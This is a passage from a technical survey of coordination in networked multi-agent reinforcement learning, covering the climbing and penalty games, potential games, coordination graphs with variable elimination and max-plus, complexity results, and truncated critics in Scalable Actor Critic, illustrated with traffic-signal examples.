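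Zhang and colleagues also give a version that fits the networked model, in which agent 1 first records its choice in its own state and agent 2's state responds one step later. The values 2/3 and 10/13 stay the same. Because of these examples, their guarantee for the plain algorithm covers only the size of the gradient, and they need a strong bonus for random behaviour to prove more.

### The climbing game

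Researchers knew of such failures long before these proofs. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff.

| | B picks b0 | B picks b1 | B picks b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A picks a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A picks a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
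| **A picks a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

At first both agents choose almost at random. Against a random partner, a0 averages −6.3, a1 averages −7.7 and a2 averages 3.7, so A turns to a2. B's averages are −6.3 for b0, −5.7 for b1 and 1.7 for b2, so B turns to b2, and the pair earns 5. While A keeps playing a2, B learns that b1 gives 6 and switches to it. A then learns that a1 gives 7 and switches too. They stay there because neither can gain by switching alone. For a0 to look better than a1, B would have to play b0 instead of b1 at least 47% of the time.

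Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which see what their partner did, learn the value of every pair of actions, and count how often the partner has played each action. Joint-action learners choose by averaging the values of the pairs, weighted by those counts. This average is close to what an independent learner estimates directly, so the extra information hardly changes behaviour. In a simple game with two matching pairs of actions worth 10 each, joint-action learners coordinated only somewhat faster than independent learners, averaged over 100 trials.

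Claus and Boutilier also prove that both kinds of learner reach an equilibrium with probability approaching 1 if exploration fades gradually and every agent keeps trying every action. In the climbing game, that equilibrium can be the one with a reward of 7 or the one with a reward of 11. The theorem also has limited practical value, because agents change plans more slowly as they explore less. A joint-action learner that has seen b2 many times must also see b1 many times before its counts change much.

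### Equal plans, misleading averages and exploration

Matignon and colleagues divide the coordination problems of independent learners into five kinds. Two are non-stationarity and randomness in the game itself, and the other three concern how agents find and keep a good joint action.

One coordination problem, called the Pareto-selection problem, is choosing between equally good equilibria. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, both agents earn 10 if both pick their first action or both pick their third. They earn a penalty k, zero or below, if one picks the first and the other the third. They earn 2 if both pick their second action, and 0 for all other pairs. Even if each agent knows that its first and third actions can both lead to the best outcome, two of the four combinations of those actions earn k.

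A good joint action can also look bad because the partner is still exploring, a problem called relative overgeneralization. In the penalty game with k = −100, the first action averages −30 against a random partner and the middle action averages 0.67, so both agents are drawn to the pair worth 2. Claus and Boutilier found that their learners reached a pair worth 10 less often as the penalty grew. Matignon and colleagues formalize the problem as a shadowed equilibrium. An equilibrium is shadowed by another joint policy if an agent that deviates alone from the equilibrium can do worse than any agent that deviates alone from the other policy. In the climbing game, the pair worth 5 shadows the pair worth 11, because a lone deviation from the pair worth 11 can give the agents −30, while one from the pair worth 5 gives them at least 0.

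The two-crossing game has no such effect at the start. Plan a looks better against a random partner, so two crossings that begin at p = q = 0.5 reach the better plan. They fail only if something has already shifted both towards b.

The remaining problem is noise from exploration. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one of them explores with probability 1 − (1−ε)^n. With ε = 0.1, this probability is 19% for two agents and 93% for a grid of 25 crossings. Matignon and colleagues point out that agents that mistake an exploratory action for a change of policy and adapt to it can unsettle one another. Exploration also worsens relative overgeneralization. In the climbing game, if B prefers b0 but picks an action at random a fraction ε of the time, a2 is a better choice for A than a0 once ε is above about 0.52.

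### What neighbours' information can repair

Seeing neighbours' actions helps an agent find out why its reward changed. Matignon and colleagues discuss a version of the climbing game in which the pair of actions worth 7 has random payoffs that average 7. If the payoffs are 14 and 0, for example, an independent learner can't tell whether a 0 came from chance or from its partner's action. An agent that sees its partner's action can average the payoffs for each pair separately.

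Learning from nearby rewards also reduces exploration noise. When ε = 0.1, at least one of a crossing and its four neighbours explores in 41% of steps, compared with 93% for the whole grid. Exploration at all 25 crossings affects the grid's total reward, but most of it does not affect nearby rewards in the same step.

When two plans are equally good, the agents need a way to settle on the same one. Claus and Boutilier mention communication and fixed conventions, and show that repeated play can also be enough. In the game with two pairs worth 10, their learners settled on each pair in about half of the trials. On a network, a convention or an exchange between two neighbours works only if it is consistent with what their other neighbours choose.

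Relative overgeneralization is harder to fix, because the outcome depends on how agents use the information. Claus and Boutilier tried an optimistic rule, under which a joint-action learner judges each action by the best payoff it could bring if the partner cooperated. In the climbing game, this gives a0 a value of 11, a1 a value of 7 and a2 a value of 6, so A chooses its part of the best pair, and B does the same. In the penalty game, the first and third actions both get a value of 10, and the rule gives agents no way to agree on one of them. It did poorly in tests with k = −10. A second rule, which multiplied the optimistic value by the estimated chance that the partner would play its part, reached a pair worth 10 every time. A third, which averaged the optimistic value with the ordinary one, did too, and incurred fewer penalties along the way. These were preliminary tests on one small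 game, but they show that knowing the joint payoffs can help if agents don't simply average them over the partner's present behaviour.

Agents that follow their own gradients can still get stuck in the two-crossing trap when they know each other's policies. At p = q = 0.1, even if each crossing knows p, q and the whole payoff table, its own best move is still to pick b more often. To escape, the crossings would have to agree to change their policies together.

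### Patches of agreement on a larger network

On a network, different areas can settle on different plans in the same game. Suppose that every pair of adjacent crossings plays the two-crossing game and the total reward is the sum over all links. A crossing then does better with plan a if more than a third of its neighbours use it. It is an equilibrium for every crossing to use b, but on the five-crossing street this equilibrium is easily upset. If crossings 1 and 2 both switch to a, crossing 3 would earn 2 with a and 1 with b, so it switches too, and 4 and 5 follow.

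A large square grid is harder to change. If a block of four crossings uses plan a, those crossings keep it, since each has two of its four neighbours on a. Each crossing next to the block has only one neighbour on a, so it stays with b. No crossing can improve the total by changing alone, although the total would be much higher if they all used a.

Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate*, analyse a closely related game. Their agents follow log-linear learning, in which one agent at a time reconsiders its action and picks each option with probability proportional to e^(β × payoff), so a larger β means fewer mistakes. They prove that with β fixed, each added link raises the long-run probability that all agents play the better action. For a given number of links, that probability is highest when every agent has the same number of neighbours.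 With three agents, β = 3 and the same one-third threshold, their formula gives 65% for agents in a line and 89% for a triangle.

Part of this gain arises because each new link adds payoff, which increases the better action's lead relative to the noise. The result describes long-run behaviour and does not limit how long agents may first remain at the worse action. Log-linear learning also requires an agent to know the payoff of each of its actions given its neighbours' current choices, and agents that learn from rewards alone lack this information.

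### What networked Markov potential games guarantee

Most guarantees for agents with their own rewards rely on a potential function. A Markov potential game has a single function Φ of the joint policy that changes by exactly as much as an agent's expected return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Agents that each improve their own return therefore all climb the same function. Every task with a common reward is a Markov potential game with Φ = J.

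Zhou and colleagues relax the definition for networks. In their networked Markov potential games, each agent i has its own function Φ_i, which only has to match the returns of agents within κ_G links:

J_j(π_j', π_{-j}) − J_j(π_j, π_{-j}) = Φ_i(π_j', π_{-j}) − Φ_i(π_j, π_{-j})

This condition must hold for every agent j within κ_G links of i and for every change of j's policy. Commuters choosing roads are an example. If N vehicles share a road, each receives a reward of −N, and the potential for one step is minus the sum of N(N−1)/2 over all roads. When a commuter leaves a road shared with one other vehicle for an empty one, its reward and the potential both rise by 1. Their equilibria may still be poor for the group, since no commuter counts the delay it causes to others.

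The guarantee is that if every agent follows the exact gradient of its own return for M rounds, the Nash gap averaged over those rounds falls in proportion to 1/√M, down to a floor that depends on the influence of agents more than κ_G links away. When agents estimate the gradient from data, getting within ε of the floor takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, so halving ε takes about 16 times as much data.

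The bound contains the size of the largest κ_G-hop neighbourhood instead of the total number of agents. But it still depends on the number of agents through a factor D, which is 1 divided by the smallest probability of visiting any global state. With 12 agents and four local states each, there are about 16.8 million global states, so D is at least that large.

The hidden-state example also casts doubt on one step of the proof. Zhou and colleagues use an inequality that bounds an agent's Nash gap by a constant times the size of its gradient. They take it from work in which every agent sees the global state. In the example at p = 1/2, the constant is finite and the gradient is zero, so the inequality implies that the gap is zero, but the gap is actually 1/3. The example uses average reward, while Zhou and colleagues discount future rewards, but the same cancellation occurs with discounting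 if L and R are equally likely at the start. The guarantee therefore seems to need a further assumption when each agent acts only on its own state.

Zhou and colleagues simulated 12 commuters travelling from four starting points to one destination, and the measured Nash gap approached zero over 4,000 rounds of training. They also used policy gradient to find each commuter's best reply, so the measurement could miss a better reply that gradient steps don't reach.

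Policies that use neighbours' states avoid some of this difficulty. In *A Scalable Game Theoretic Approach for Coordination of Multiple Dynamic Systems*, Shibl and Gupta (2024) let each agent act on the states of its κ-hop neighbourhood in a Markov potential game. They state that learning converges to a joint policy at which no agent can gain more than ε = r_max γ^(κ+1)/(1−γ) by changing only its own policy, where r_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1, the largest possible return is 10 and ε is 8.1 for κ = 1, which is almost no guarantee. Getting ε below 0.1 takes κ = 43.

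Shibl and Gupta start from a theorem that they describe too strongly, as convergence to the optimal Nash equilibrium. In the two-crossing game, which is a Markov potential game, their learning rule, natural policy gradient, raises p only when q is above 1/3. If the crossings start at p = q = 0.3, they end at plan b, where the Nash gap is zero but the reward is half the maximum.

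## The cost of choosing actions jointly

Two crossings stuck on plan b could escape if they chose together at every step, since a controller that compares all four pairs of plans picks (a,a) at once. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of 20 agents with five actions each, which have 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, joint actions in every state. Trying each one once in a single state, at five seconds per step, would take 15 million years. Coordination complexity is the computation, messages and samples needed to find a good joint action or joint policy.

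### A value made of small terms

A coordination graph, introduced in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (2001), reduces this cost by writing the team's value as a sum of small terms:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_i(s,a_i) + Σ Q_ij(s,a_i,a_j)

The first sum runs over agents and the second over the links of the graph. If the 20 agents form a chain, there are 19 links, and each link needs a table of 5 × 5 = 25 entries. That makes 475 entries per state, plus five for each agent's own term.

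The coordination graph need not match the dependence graph. An action's influence spreads over time, so the exact Q-function usually contains terms that join distant crossings, and a sum over neighbouring pairs only approximates it. The sum is exact if only the immediate reward counts and that reward is a sum over agents and links.

### Removing agents one at a time

Suppose four crossings stand in a row and each neighbouring pair plays the two-crossing game. Crossing 4 also has a busy side road, which makes plan b worth 3 more there. The total is 6 whether everyone picks a or everyone picks b. Everyone picking b is an equilibrium, because any crossing that switched alone would lower the total.

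Variable elimination finds the best joint action without listing all 16. Crossing 4 goes first and works out its best reply to each plan of crossing 3. If crossing 3 picks a, plan a earns 2 and plan b earns 3, so the best reply is b. If crossing 3 picks b, the best reply is again b, which earns 1 + 3 = 4. Crossing 4 sends the values 3 and 4 to crossing 3 and drops out. Crossing 3 adds them to its payoffs with crossing 2 and works out its best replies, and crossing 2 then does the same.

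| Crossing removed | Reply and value if the next crossing picks a | Reply and value if the next crossing picks b |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | b, 3 | b, 4 |
| 3 | a, 5 | b, 5 |
| 2 | a, 7 | b, 6 |

Crossing 1 now compares 7 with 6, the total when every crossing picks b, and picks a. A second pass runs back along the street. Crossing 2 looks up its reply to a, which is a. Crossing 3 does the same, and crossing 4 replies with b. The result, (a,a,a,b), earns 7, the highest total possible.

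Each removal compares four combinations, so the street needs 12 comparisons instead of 16. The saving grows quickly with size. For agents with five actions each, Garrido-Merchán counts 75 operations for a chain of four, which has 625 joint actions, and 475 for a chain of 20.

The procedure also settles ties. In *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation* (Kok and Vlassis, 2006), an agent with several equally good replies picks one at random, since it tells its neighbours its choice. Two agents with two equally good plans therefore never choose different ones. The drawback is that every agent except the last one removed must wait for the second pass to learn its action, so an interrupted run leaves most agents without a decision. On a chain of 20 agents, removing them from one end takes 19 messages out and 19 back, sent one after another.

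### Why the shape of the graph matters

*Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) gives an example of four agents in a ring, where agent 4 is linked to agents 2 and 3. Before agent 4 can be removed from the joint maximization, it must find its best action for every combination of actions by agents 2 and 3. The resulting table depends on both of their actions, so it links agents 2 and 3, which had no link before.

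The induced width of a graph, for a given order of removing agents, is the largest number of neighbours any agent has when it is removed, counting links added by earlier removals. If every agent has m actions, removing an agent with w neighbours requires comparing m^(w+1) combinations of actions, so the computation grows exponentially with the width. The table gives the width for 25 agents with five actions each, removed in the best order.

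| Graph | Induced width | Combinations in the largest removal |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 25 |
| Ring | 2 | 125 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 5 | 15,625 |
| Every pair linked | 24 | about 3 × 10^17 |

On the 5 × 5 grid, removing crossings row by row leaves five crossings bordering the removed part. The highest reward the removed part can get depends on the actions of all five, so the algorithm needs a table over their joint actions. This is easy to compute, but a 20 × 20 grid has width 20, and one removal then compares about 4.8 × 10^14 combinations of actions. If every pair of crossings is linked, the first removal already compares every joint action, so elimination doesn't reduce the computation.

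The order in which agents are removed changes the amount of computation but not the answer. In a star, where one hub is linked to every other agent, removing the hub first links all the others to one another, while removing the outer agents first keeps the width at 1. Finding the best order is NP-complete, but Kok and Vlassis note that good rules of thumb exist, such as removing the agent with the fewest neighbours first.

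### Max-plus and what it loses on cycles

Max-plus, also called max-sum, avoids the large tables. Every agent i repeatedly sends each neighbour j one number for each of j's actions:

μ_ij(a_j) = max over a_i of [ Q_i(a_i) + Q_ij(a_i,a_j) + Σ μ_ki(a_i) ] + c_ij

The sum covers the messages from i's other neighbours k, and the constant c_ij keeps the numbers small. The message estimates how much the part of the network behind agent i can earn, given j's action. Each agent then picks the action that maximises the sum of its own term and its incoming messages.

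On the four-crossing street, the messages towards crossing 1 settle at the values in the table of replies, which are 3 and 4, then 5 and 5, then 7 and 6. On any graph without cycles, the messages stop changing after finitely many rounds, and the resulting joint action is optimal if there are no ties. Computing a message never requires a table over several neighbours, so the computation per message does not depend on the width. A 5 × 5 grid has 40 links, and a round of 80 messages requires comparing 2,000 combinations. A 20 × 20 grid requires 38,000 comparisons per round.

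When the network has cycles, an agent's own payoffs come back to it through its neighbours and are counted again. Suppose four crossings in a ring play the two-crossing game on every link and start with messages of zero. The messages for plans a and b are 2 and 1 after one round, 4 and 2 after two, and 6 and 4 after three. After that, each grows by 2 per round indefinitely, although the whole ring can earn only 8. If the average is subtracted from each message, the messages settle at 1 and −1, and every crossing correctly picks a.

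Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, note that this normalization often makes messages converge on graphs with cycles but does not guarantee it, and the resulting joint action may not be the best. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses damping, which blends each new message with the previous one. For exploration, it adds noise to the payoff terms before the messages start, so that the agents explore coordinated joint actions. Randomly changing individual actions after the joint choice would break the coordination.

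### Learning the terms

In the Q-learning version of coordinated reinforcement learning, the method of Guestrin and colleagues, each agent keeps its own local term. After each step, the agents run elimination on the next state to find the highest joint value there, and compute one shared error:

Δ = r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)

Each agent then adjusts the parameters of its own term in proportion to Δ. It does not need to know how the other agents represent their terms, so one could use a table and another a neural network. But r and Q are team totals, so the agents must sum them across the network. Guestrin and colleagues give no convergence guarantee for this version.

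Kok and Vlassis's sparse cooperative Q-learning instead computes each agent's error from its own reward and its own contribution to the best joint value, so learning needs no network-wide sum. They compare splitting the value into one term per agent, which covers the agent and all its neighbours, with splitting it into one term per link. For example, if every crossing in a grid has five signal phases, the term for a crossing with four neighbours needs 5^5 = 3,125 entries per state, while the term for a link needs 25. The computation for the link version with max-plus grows linearly with the size of the problem, and all their variants found better policies than earlier methods of the same family. Kuyer, Whiteson and colleagues (2008) applied max-plus to traffic lights. In earlier work, each light had chosen the locally best action.

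Both methods also reduce non-stationarity, because each pair's term includes the neighbour's action, as a centralized critic does. The benefit is complete only if the sum of terms can represent the true value. If crossing 3's queue also depends on a crossing outside the pair, the pair's term learns an average over that crossing's behaviour and drifts when the behaviour changes.

*Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Networked Distributed POMDPs* (Zhang and Lesser, 2011) extended the approach to networks such as sensor arrays, where agents interact locally and see only part of the state. The agents learn without a model of the environment and coordinate their learning through distributed constraint optimization, the family of algorithms that includes max-plus. The method can learn a globally optimal policy if the network has a property called groupwise observability. In tests,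 agents that communicated during both learning and execution clearly beat nearly optimal policies computed in advance for agents that did not communicate. The baseline used an accurate model, so the gain can be attributed to communication.

These early methods stored tables or needed a separate function for each link. Deep coordination graphs use one neural network for all links, which takes the observation histories of the two linked agents as input, so experience on one link improves the estimates for all. Böhmer and colleagues tested them on eight agents hunting eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Two neighbouring agents had to catch a prey together to earn a reward of 10, and an agent that tried alone received a penalty, which can lead to relative overgeneralization. Without a penalty, a version with no links did as well as one with a link between every pair of agents. At a penalty of −1.5,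 the version without links failed completely, while the fully linked version reached the best possible return.

The sparse graphs did less well. At a penalty of −2, agents linked in a ring, a line or a star succeeded in some runs and failed completely in others. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early catches were made by agents without a shared term. Hunters move, so a fixed ring often leaves two agents at the same prey unlinked. This is less of a problem for traffic lights, which stay in place. The most reliable results came from linking all agents, which goes beyond sharing information with neighbours. On the StarCraft battles, the links made little difference on almost all maps, probably because that benchmark does not penalise lone attempts in this way.

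Later work tries to reduce the communication the graph requires or to make the graph more expressive. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2021) learns which links matter in each situation, because running message passing for every action is impractical with limited bandwidth. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) goes beyond the plain sums that max-sum is limited to. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) lists further variants that group agents or let the links change over time.

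### Seeing neighbours' choices before choosing

Another approach drops the repeated messages and lets agents choose in turn. Crossing 1 picks its plan and tells crossing 2, which then replies. Crossing 2 learns separately that a is the best reply to a and b the best reply to b. Once crossing 2 has learned both, crossing 1 compares a payoff of 2 for a with 1 for b and picks a, however rarely it picked a before. The threshold of 1/3 no longer applies, because crossing 2 doesn't have to guess crossing 1's plan. Such a joint policy is not a product policy, so the crossings can also switch between plans at random and still always match.

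The standard version of this idea shows each agent the choices of all agents before it, which takes a lot of resources in a large team. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, work out which of these choices an agent can ignore. Agent i must see the action of every earlier agent linked to i or to any later agent. On a chain, each agent needs to see only the one before it. On a 5 × 5 grid in row order, an agent needs to see up to five, the same set of agents that elimination has to track.

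Their smallest example shows why the rule matters. Three agents in a row earn 2 if all play action 0 and 1.2 if all play action 1. If agent 2 sees agent 1's choice and agent 3 sees agent 2's, then when agent 1 switches from action 1 to action 0, the other two switch too. If agents 1 and 3 choose first and agent 2 chooses after them, all three can stay at action 1. Agent 1 can get agent 2 to switch, but agent 3 has already chosen, so the total does not improve.

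Ding and colleagues prove that tabular policy iteration reaches a globally optimal policy in finitely many steps if the graph satisfies the rule. The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state, that each update has a unique best action, and that the team's value is a sum over links. In one-step games on stars, rings, trees and meshes, both the sparse and the full version found the optimum, while independent policies often stopped at a worse equilibrium. On a simulated 3 × 3 grid of traffic lights with local observations, the gain over independent policies was marginal, although learning was faster, and deep coordination graphs had trouble converging. Ding and colleagues attribute the small gain to the local observations, but the traffic task may also have few suboptimal equilibria.

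*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) learns the dependencies instead of deriving them from a known graph. It builds a graph with one node for every action of every agent, and each agent chooses an action using its own observation and a summary of how its actions relate to other agents' actions.

### How hard the problem is in general

Theoretical work on network coordination games shows how much can be gained from better algorithms. In these games, each link has a payoff table that gives both of its agents the same payoff, and an agent's reward is the sum of its payoffs over its links. These are potential games, with the total payoff over all links as the potential, so they always have a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no agent randomizes.

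Finding such an equilibrium is PLS-complete. PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems that ask for a solution no single small change can improve, where an improving change can be found quickly if one exists. PLS-complete problems are the hardest in the class and most likely have no polynomial-time algorithm. Ishizuka and Kamiyama (2022), in *On Finding Pure Nash Equilibria of Discrete Preference Games*, report that the problem remains PLS-complete even if each agent has two actions and at most five neighbours. The case of at most four neighbours, which includes street grids, was open in 2022. Polynomial-time algorithms exist when the smallest possible induced width grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of agents. They also exist for games in which each agent has exactly three links and linked agents gain by choosing differently.

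These results are about finding any equilibrium, even a poor one. The best joint action is an equilibrium, so finding it is at least as hard. The hard cases have links with conflicting payoffs, whereas if every link carries the two-crossing game, the best joint action is for everyone to pick a.

Bounded degree helps more when payoffs are not worst-case. Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos (2024), in *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search*, assume that random noise is added to every payoff. With n agents, m links, k actions per agent and at most Δ neighbours each, the expected number of one-at-a-time improvements is at most of order k^(4Δ+6) · n · m² · φ, where φ shrinks as the noise spreads more widely. For a fixed Δ this is polynomial, whereas without noise every improvement path from some starting points is exponentially long. The bound is loose, since two actions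 and four neighbours already give a factor of 2^22, about four million. For graphs of any degree and a fixed number of actions, *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* (2018) gives a slightly weaker, quasi-polynomial bound.

A pure equilibrium may not exist when an agent's payoff depends on a neighbour whose own payoff does not depend on that agent. *Constrained Pure Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2016) reports that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

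### Joint choice or separate policies

Independent learners avoid computing a joint action at decision time, but they may settle on a poor equilibrium. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) studies networks where an agent adopts an action only if enough of its neighbours do. Even where full adoption is best for all and the most robust to rare mistakes, agents that reply to their neighbours' current choices, or that learn by reinforcement with a long memory, can get stuck in a worse equilibrium. The number of these poor equilibria grows exponentially with the number of agents. The analysis uses approximate methods from statistical physics that suit networks with few short cycles, so it applies less directly to a street grid.

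Choosing actions jointly avoids such coordination failures when the payoff terms are accurate and the search over them succeeds, but agents must exchange messages at every step for as long as the system runs. Localized policies with truncated critics also reduce table size, and they need messages only during training. Whether the extra messages are practical depends mostly on the length of a step. If a message takes 50 milliseconds, ten rounds of max-plus take half a second, which fits easily into the five-second steps of Chu and colleagues' traffic grid. Vehicles in a platoon that adjust their speed ten times a second would fall five decisions behind in that time. For radios, the messages may also use up the capacity that the agents are trying to share.

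Guestrin and colleagues point out that agents can avoid sending messages if they all have the same observations, because each can run the elimination alone and work out what the others will do. The agents must then all use the same terms, order of removal and rule for ties.

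## Value estimates built from a neighbourhood

Agents that act without exchanging messages still need value estimates to learn from, but a table over every state and action in the network is too large to store. A truncated critic estimates values from only the states and actions in a κ-hop neighbourhood. This makes the table much smaller, but the estimates are accurate only if agents outside the neighbourhood have little effect on the values inside it. Discounting partly ensures this, because influence takes time to travel across a network and later rewards count for less.

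### Influence travels one hop per step

Let Q_i(s,a) be the expected discounted sum of agent i's own rewards when the whole network starts with state s and joint action a, and every agent then follows its current policy. Write N_i^κ for the κ-hop neighbourhood of agent i. The exponential decay property, as Qu and colleagues define it, is

|Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s',a')| ≤ cρ^(κ+1)

for every agent, every localized policy, every κ, and any two starting points that agree inside N_i^κ. Outside N_i^κ they may differ in any way. The constant ρ lies between 0 and 1, so each extra hop multiplies the limit by ρ.

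Any network with factorized transitions, localized policies and bounded rewards has this property with ρ = γ. For example, suppose κ = 2 on a long street, and two starting points agree on crossings 8 to 12 but differ everywhere else. The state of crossing 10 depends on the starting values at crossings 9 to 11 at step 1, and on those at crossings 8 to 12 at step 2. Crossings 7 and 13 can make a difference only from step 3. In general, the probabilities of agent i's state and action at step t depend only on starting states and actions within t hops, so two starting points that agree within κ hops of agent i give it the same expected rewards from step 0 to step κ.

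From step κ+1 on, they may differ. If every reward lies between 0 and r̄, the difference is at most r̄ per step, and the discounted differences add up to at most

r̄(γ^(κ+1) + γ^(κ+2) + …) = r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1−γ)

The property therefore holds with c = r̄/(1−γ).

This limit is weak. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, Q_i lies between 0 and 10, and the limit at κ = 2 is 7.3. Some networks reach it. Suppose each crossing's state is 0 or 1 and its reward equals its state. At every step, each crossing copies the state of the crossing to its right, and the last crossing never changes. Crossing 10's reward at step t is then the starting state of crossing 10 + t. Switching the starting states of all crossings more than two hops to the right of crossing 10 from 0 to 1 raises crossing 10's Q-value by 7.3.

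That street never forgets where it started. If starting conditions fade, the limit is tighter. Qu and colleagues measure fading by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that, from any starting point, the distribution of agent i's state and action at step t is within c'μ^t of its long-run distribution, with μ below 1. Two starting points then differ by at most 2c'μ^t at step t, and the limit becomes

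2c'r̄(γμ)^(κ+1)/(1−γμ)

With c' = 1 and μ = 0.5, this is about 0.33 at κ = 2. Only each agent's own state and action need to settle quickly, which is weaker than requiring the whole network to settle quickly.

The table compares the two limits with the size of one agent's critic when each agent has two states and two actions.

| κ | Entries on a line | Entries on a square grid | Basic limit | Limit with fast mixing |
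|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 9.0 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 64 | 1,024 | 8.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1,024 | about 67 million | 7.3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 16,384 | about 10^15 | 6.6 | 0.15 |

A single table for all 20 agents on a line would have about 10^12 entries. With κ = 2, the 20 separate tables have about 20,000 entries in total. The saving is smaller on a grid, where a neighbourhood of radius 3 contains 25 agents.

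Heavy traffic may not mix quickly enough for the mixing formula to help. If μ = 0.99 per five-second step, half of the starting difference remains after almost six minutes. The formula then gives a limit of 13 at κ = 2, which is worse than the basic limit and larger than the whole range of Q-values.

### Scalable Actor Critic, step by step

Scalable Actor Critic, the algorithm of Qu and colleagues, gives each agent a table Q̂_i with one entry for every combination of states and actions in N_i^κ. The decay property justifies the smaller table, because if an entry is any weighted average of the true Q-values over the possible states and actions outside the neighbourhood, it is within cρ^(κ+1) of each of those Q-values.

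Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round, the network begins from a newly drawn state, every agent chooses an action with its current policy, and every agent sets its table to zero. For the next T steps, the agents keep acting but don't change their policies. After each step, agent i learns the states and actions of the agents in N_i^κ. Let z stand for that combination before the step and z' for the one after it. The agent then changes a single entry:

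Q̂_i(z) ← (1−w)Q̂_i(z) + w[r_i + γQ̂_i(z')]

The step size w shrinks over the round roughly as one over the number of steps. With γ = 0.9 and w = 0.1, if the entry is 6, the reward is 0.8 and the next entry is 7, the target is 0.8 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.1 and the entry moves to 6 + 0.1 × (7.1 − 6) = 6.11.

This is the ordinary temporal-difference update, applied as if the neighbourhood were the whole network. Two situations that look the same within κ hops but differ further away share an entry, and its estimate moves towards an average of their values.

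At the end of the round, each agent goes back over the T+1 recorded steps and estimates its gradient:

g_i = Σ_t γ^t · (1/n) Σ_j Q̂_j(z_j(t)) · ∇ log π_i(a_i(t)|s_i(t))

The inner sum runs over the agents j in N_i^κ, and z_j(t) is the combination of states and actions in j's own neighbourhood at step t. Agent i adds its neighbours' critics to its own because the goal is the total reward. If the signal at crossing 3 sends vehicles to crossing 4, their delay there appears in Q̂_4, not Q̂_3. Finally, each agent moves its policy parameters by η_m g_i, where the actor step size η_m falls as 1/√(m+1) with the round number m.

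Leaving out the critics of agents more than κ hops away introduces no further bias, because for any such agent j, Q̂_j does not depend on agent i's action. Suppose agent i picks each of two signals half the time, so that the gradient term is +0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other. A distant critic with value 7 then contributes +3.5 half the time and −3.5 the other half, which averages to zero. The only error comes from truncating the critics, and it is at most cL_iρ^(κ+1)/(1−γ), where L_i is the largest size of ∇ log π_i.

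Compared with independent learning (κ = 0), a larger κ both gives the critic more information and makes the actor account for the effects of its actions on more of its neighbours' rewards.

If the agents form a line and κ = 2, an agent needs the states and actions of four others at every training step, and their critics' values at the end of each round. The neighbourhood comes from the dependence graph, so these agents may have no data link between them. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that communication beyond direct neighbours may be unrealistic in some applications.

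Qu and colleagues extend the method to directed graphs by redefining agent i's neighbourhood as the agents whose influence reaches i, which on a one-way street are the upstream agents. This is right for the critic, and on a line it cuts the κ = 2 table from 1,024 entries to 64. The actor's update, however, should use the critics of the agents that i influences, which are downstream. Summing the upstream critics would miss the delays that i's own signal causes.

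### What the guarantee covers

The convergence theorem for Scalable Actor Critic rests on four assumptions. First, rewards are bounded and each agent has finitely many states and actions. Second, the exponential decay property holds. Third, the policies are smooth enough that the gradient does not change abruptly. Fourth, there is enough exploration that, for some number of steps τ and some probability σ above zero, every combination of states and actions in a neighbourhood has at least probability σ of occurring τ steps later, from any starting point and under any policy.

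Under these conditions, with high probability, the squared size of the gradient ∇J, averaged over M rounds, is at most a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√M plus

12L²cr̄ρ^(κ+1)/(1−γ)^5

where L bounds the gradient of the log of the joint policy. The second term is a floor that more training does not remove. Once the rounds are long enough, the method reaches an approximate stationary point, where the gradient is small. As the trap on plan b showed, a stationary point can still be a poor joint policy.

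The bound shows how the error shrinks with κ but gives little indication of its size. At γ = 0.9, the factor 12/(1−γ)^5 is 1.2 million, and offsetting it takes about 18 extra hops even with ρ = 0.45. The guarantee for the learned critic is also much weaker than the limit on truncation error alone. After a long round, an entry may still be off by 2cρ^(κ+1)/(1−γ)². In the fast-mixing example, this is 66 at κ = 2, on a scale of 10. It falls below 1 only at κ = 8, where a table for agents arranged in a line has about 17 billion entries. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors may be far smaller.

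By the theorem, about 1/ε² rounds of about 1/ε² steps each, ignoring logarithms, are enough to bring the averaged squared gradient down to the order of ε, where ε is the floor for the chosen κ. Halving ε therefore multiplies the total number of steps by about 16. The sufficient length of a round also grows as 1/σ². If all combinations are equally likely, σ on a line is 1/64 for κ = 1 and 1/1,024 for κ = 2, so at the same accuracy the sufficient length is about 256 times as long for κ = 2.

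The exploration assumption also limits the proof to policies that keep every action possible. If an agent always showed green for the main road, the combinations in which it shows red would never occur, and σ would be zero.

The shape of the network also affects truncation differently from variable elimination. In a star with 20 agents, elimination takes little computation, but every outer agent is within two hops of every other, so a truncated critic with κ = 2 covers the whole network and needs all 10^12 entries. On a long ring, the neighbourhoods stay as small as on a line.

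### Average rewards and changing networks

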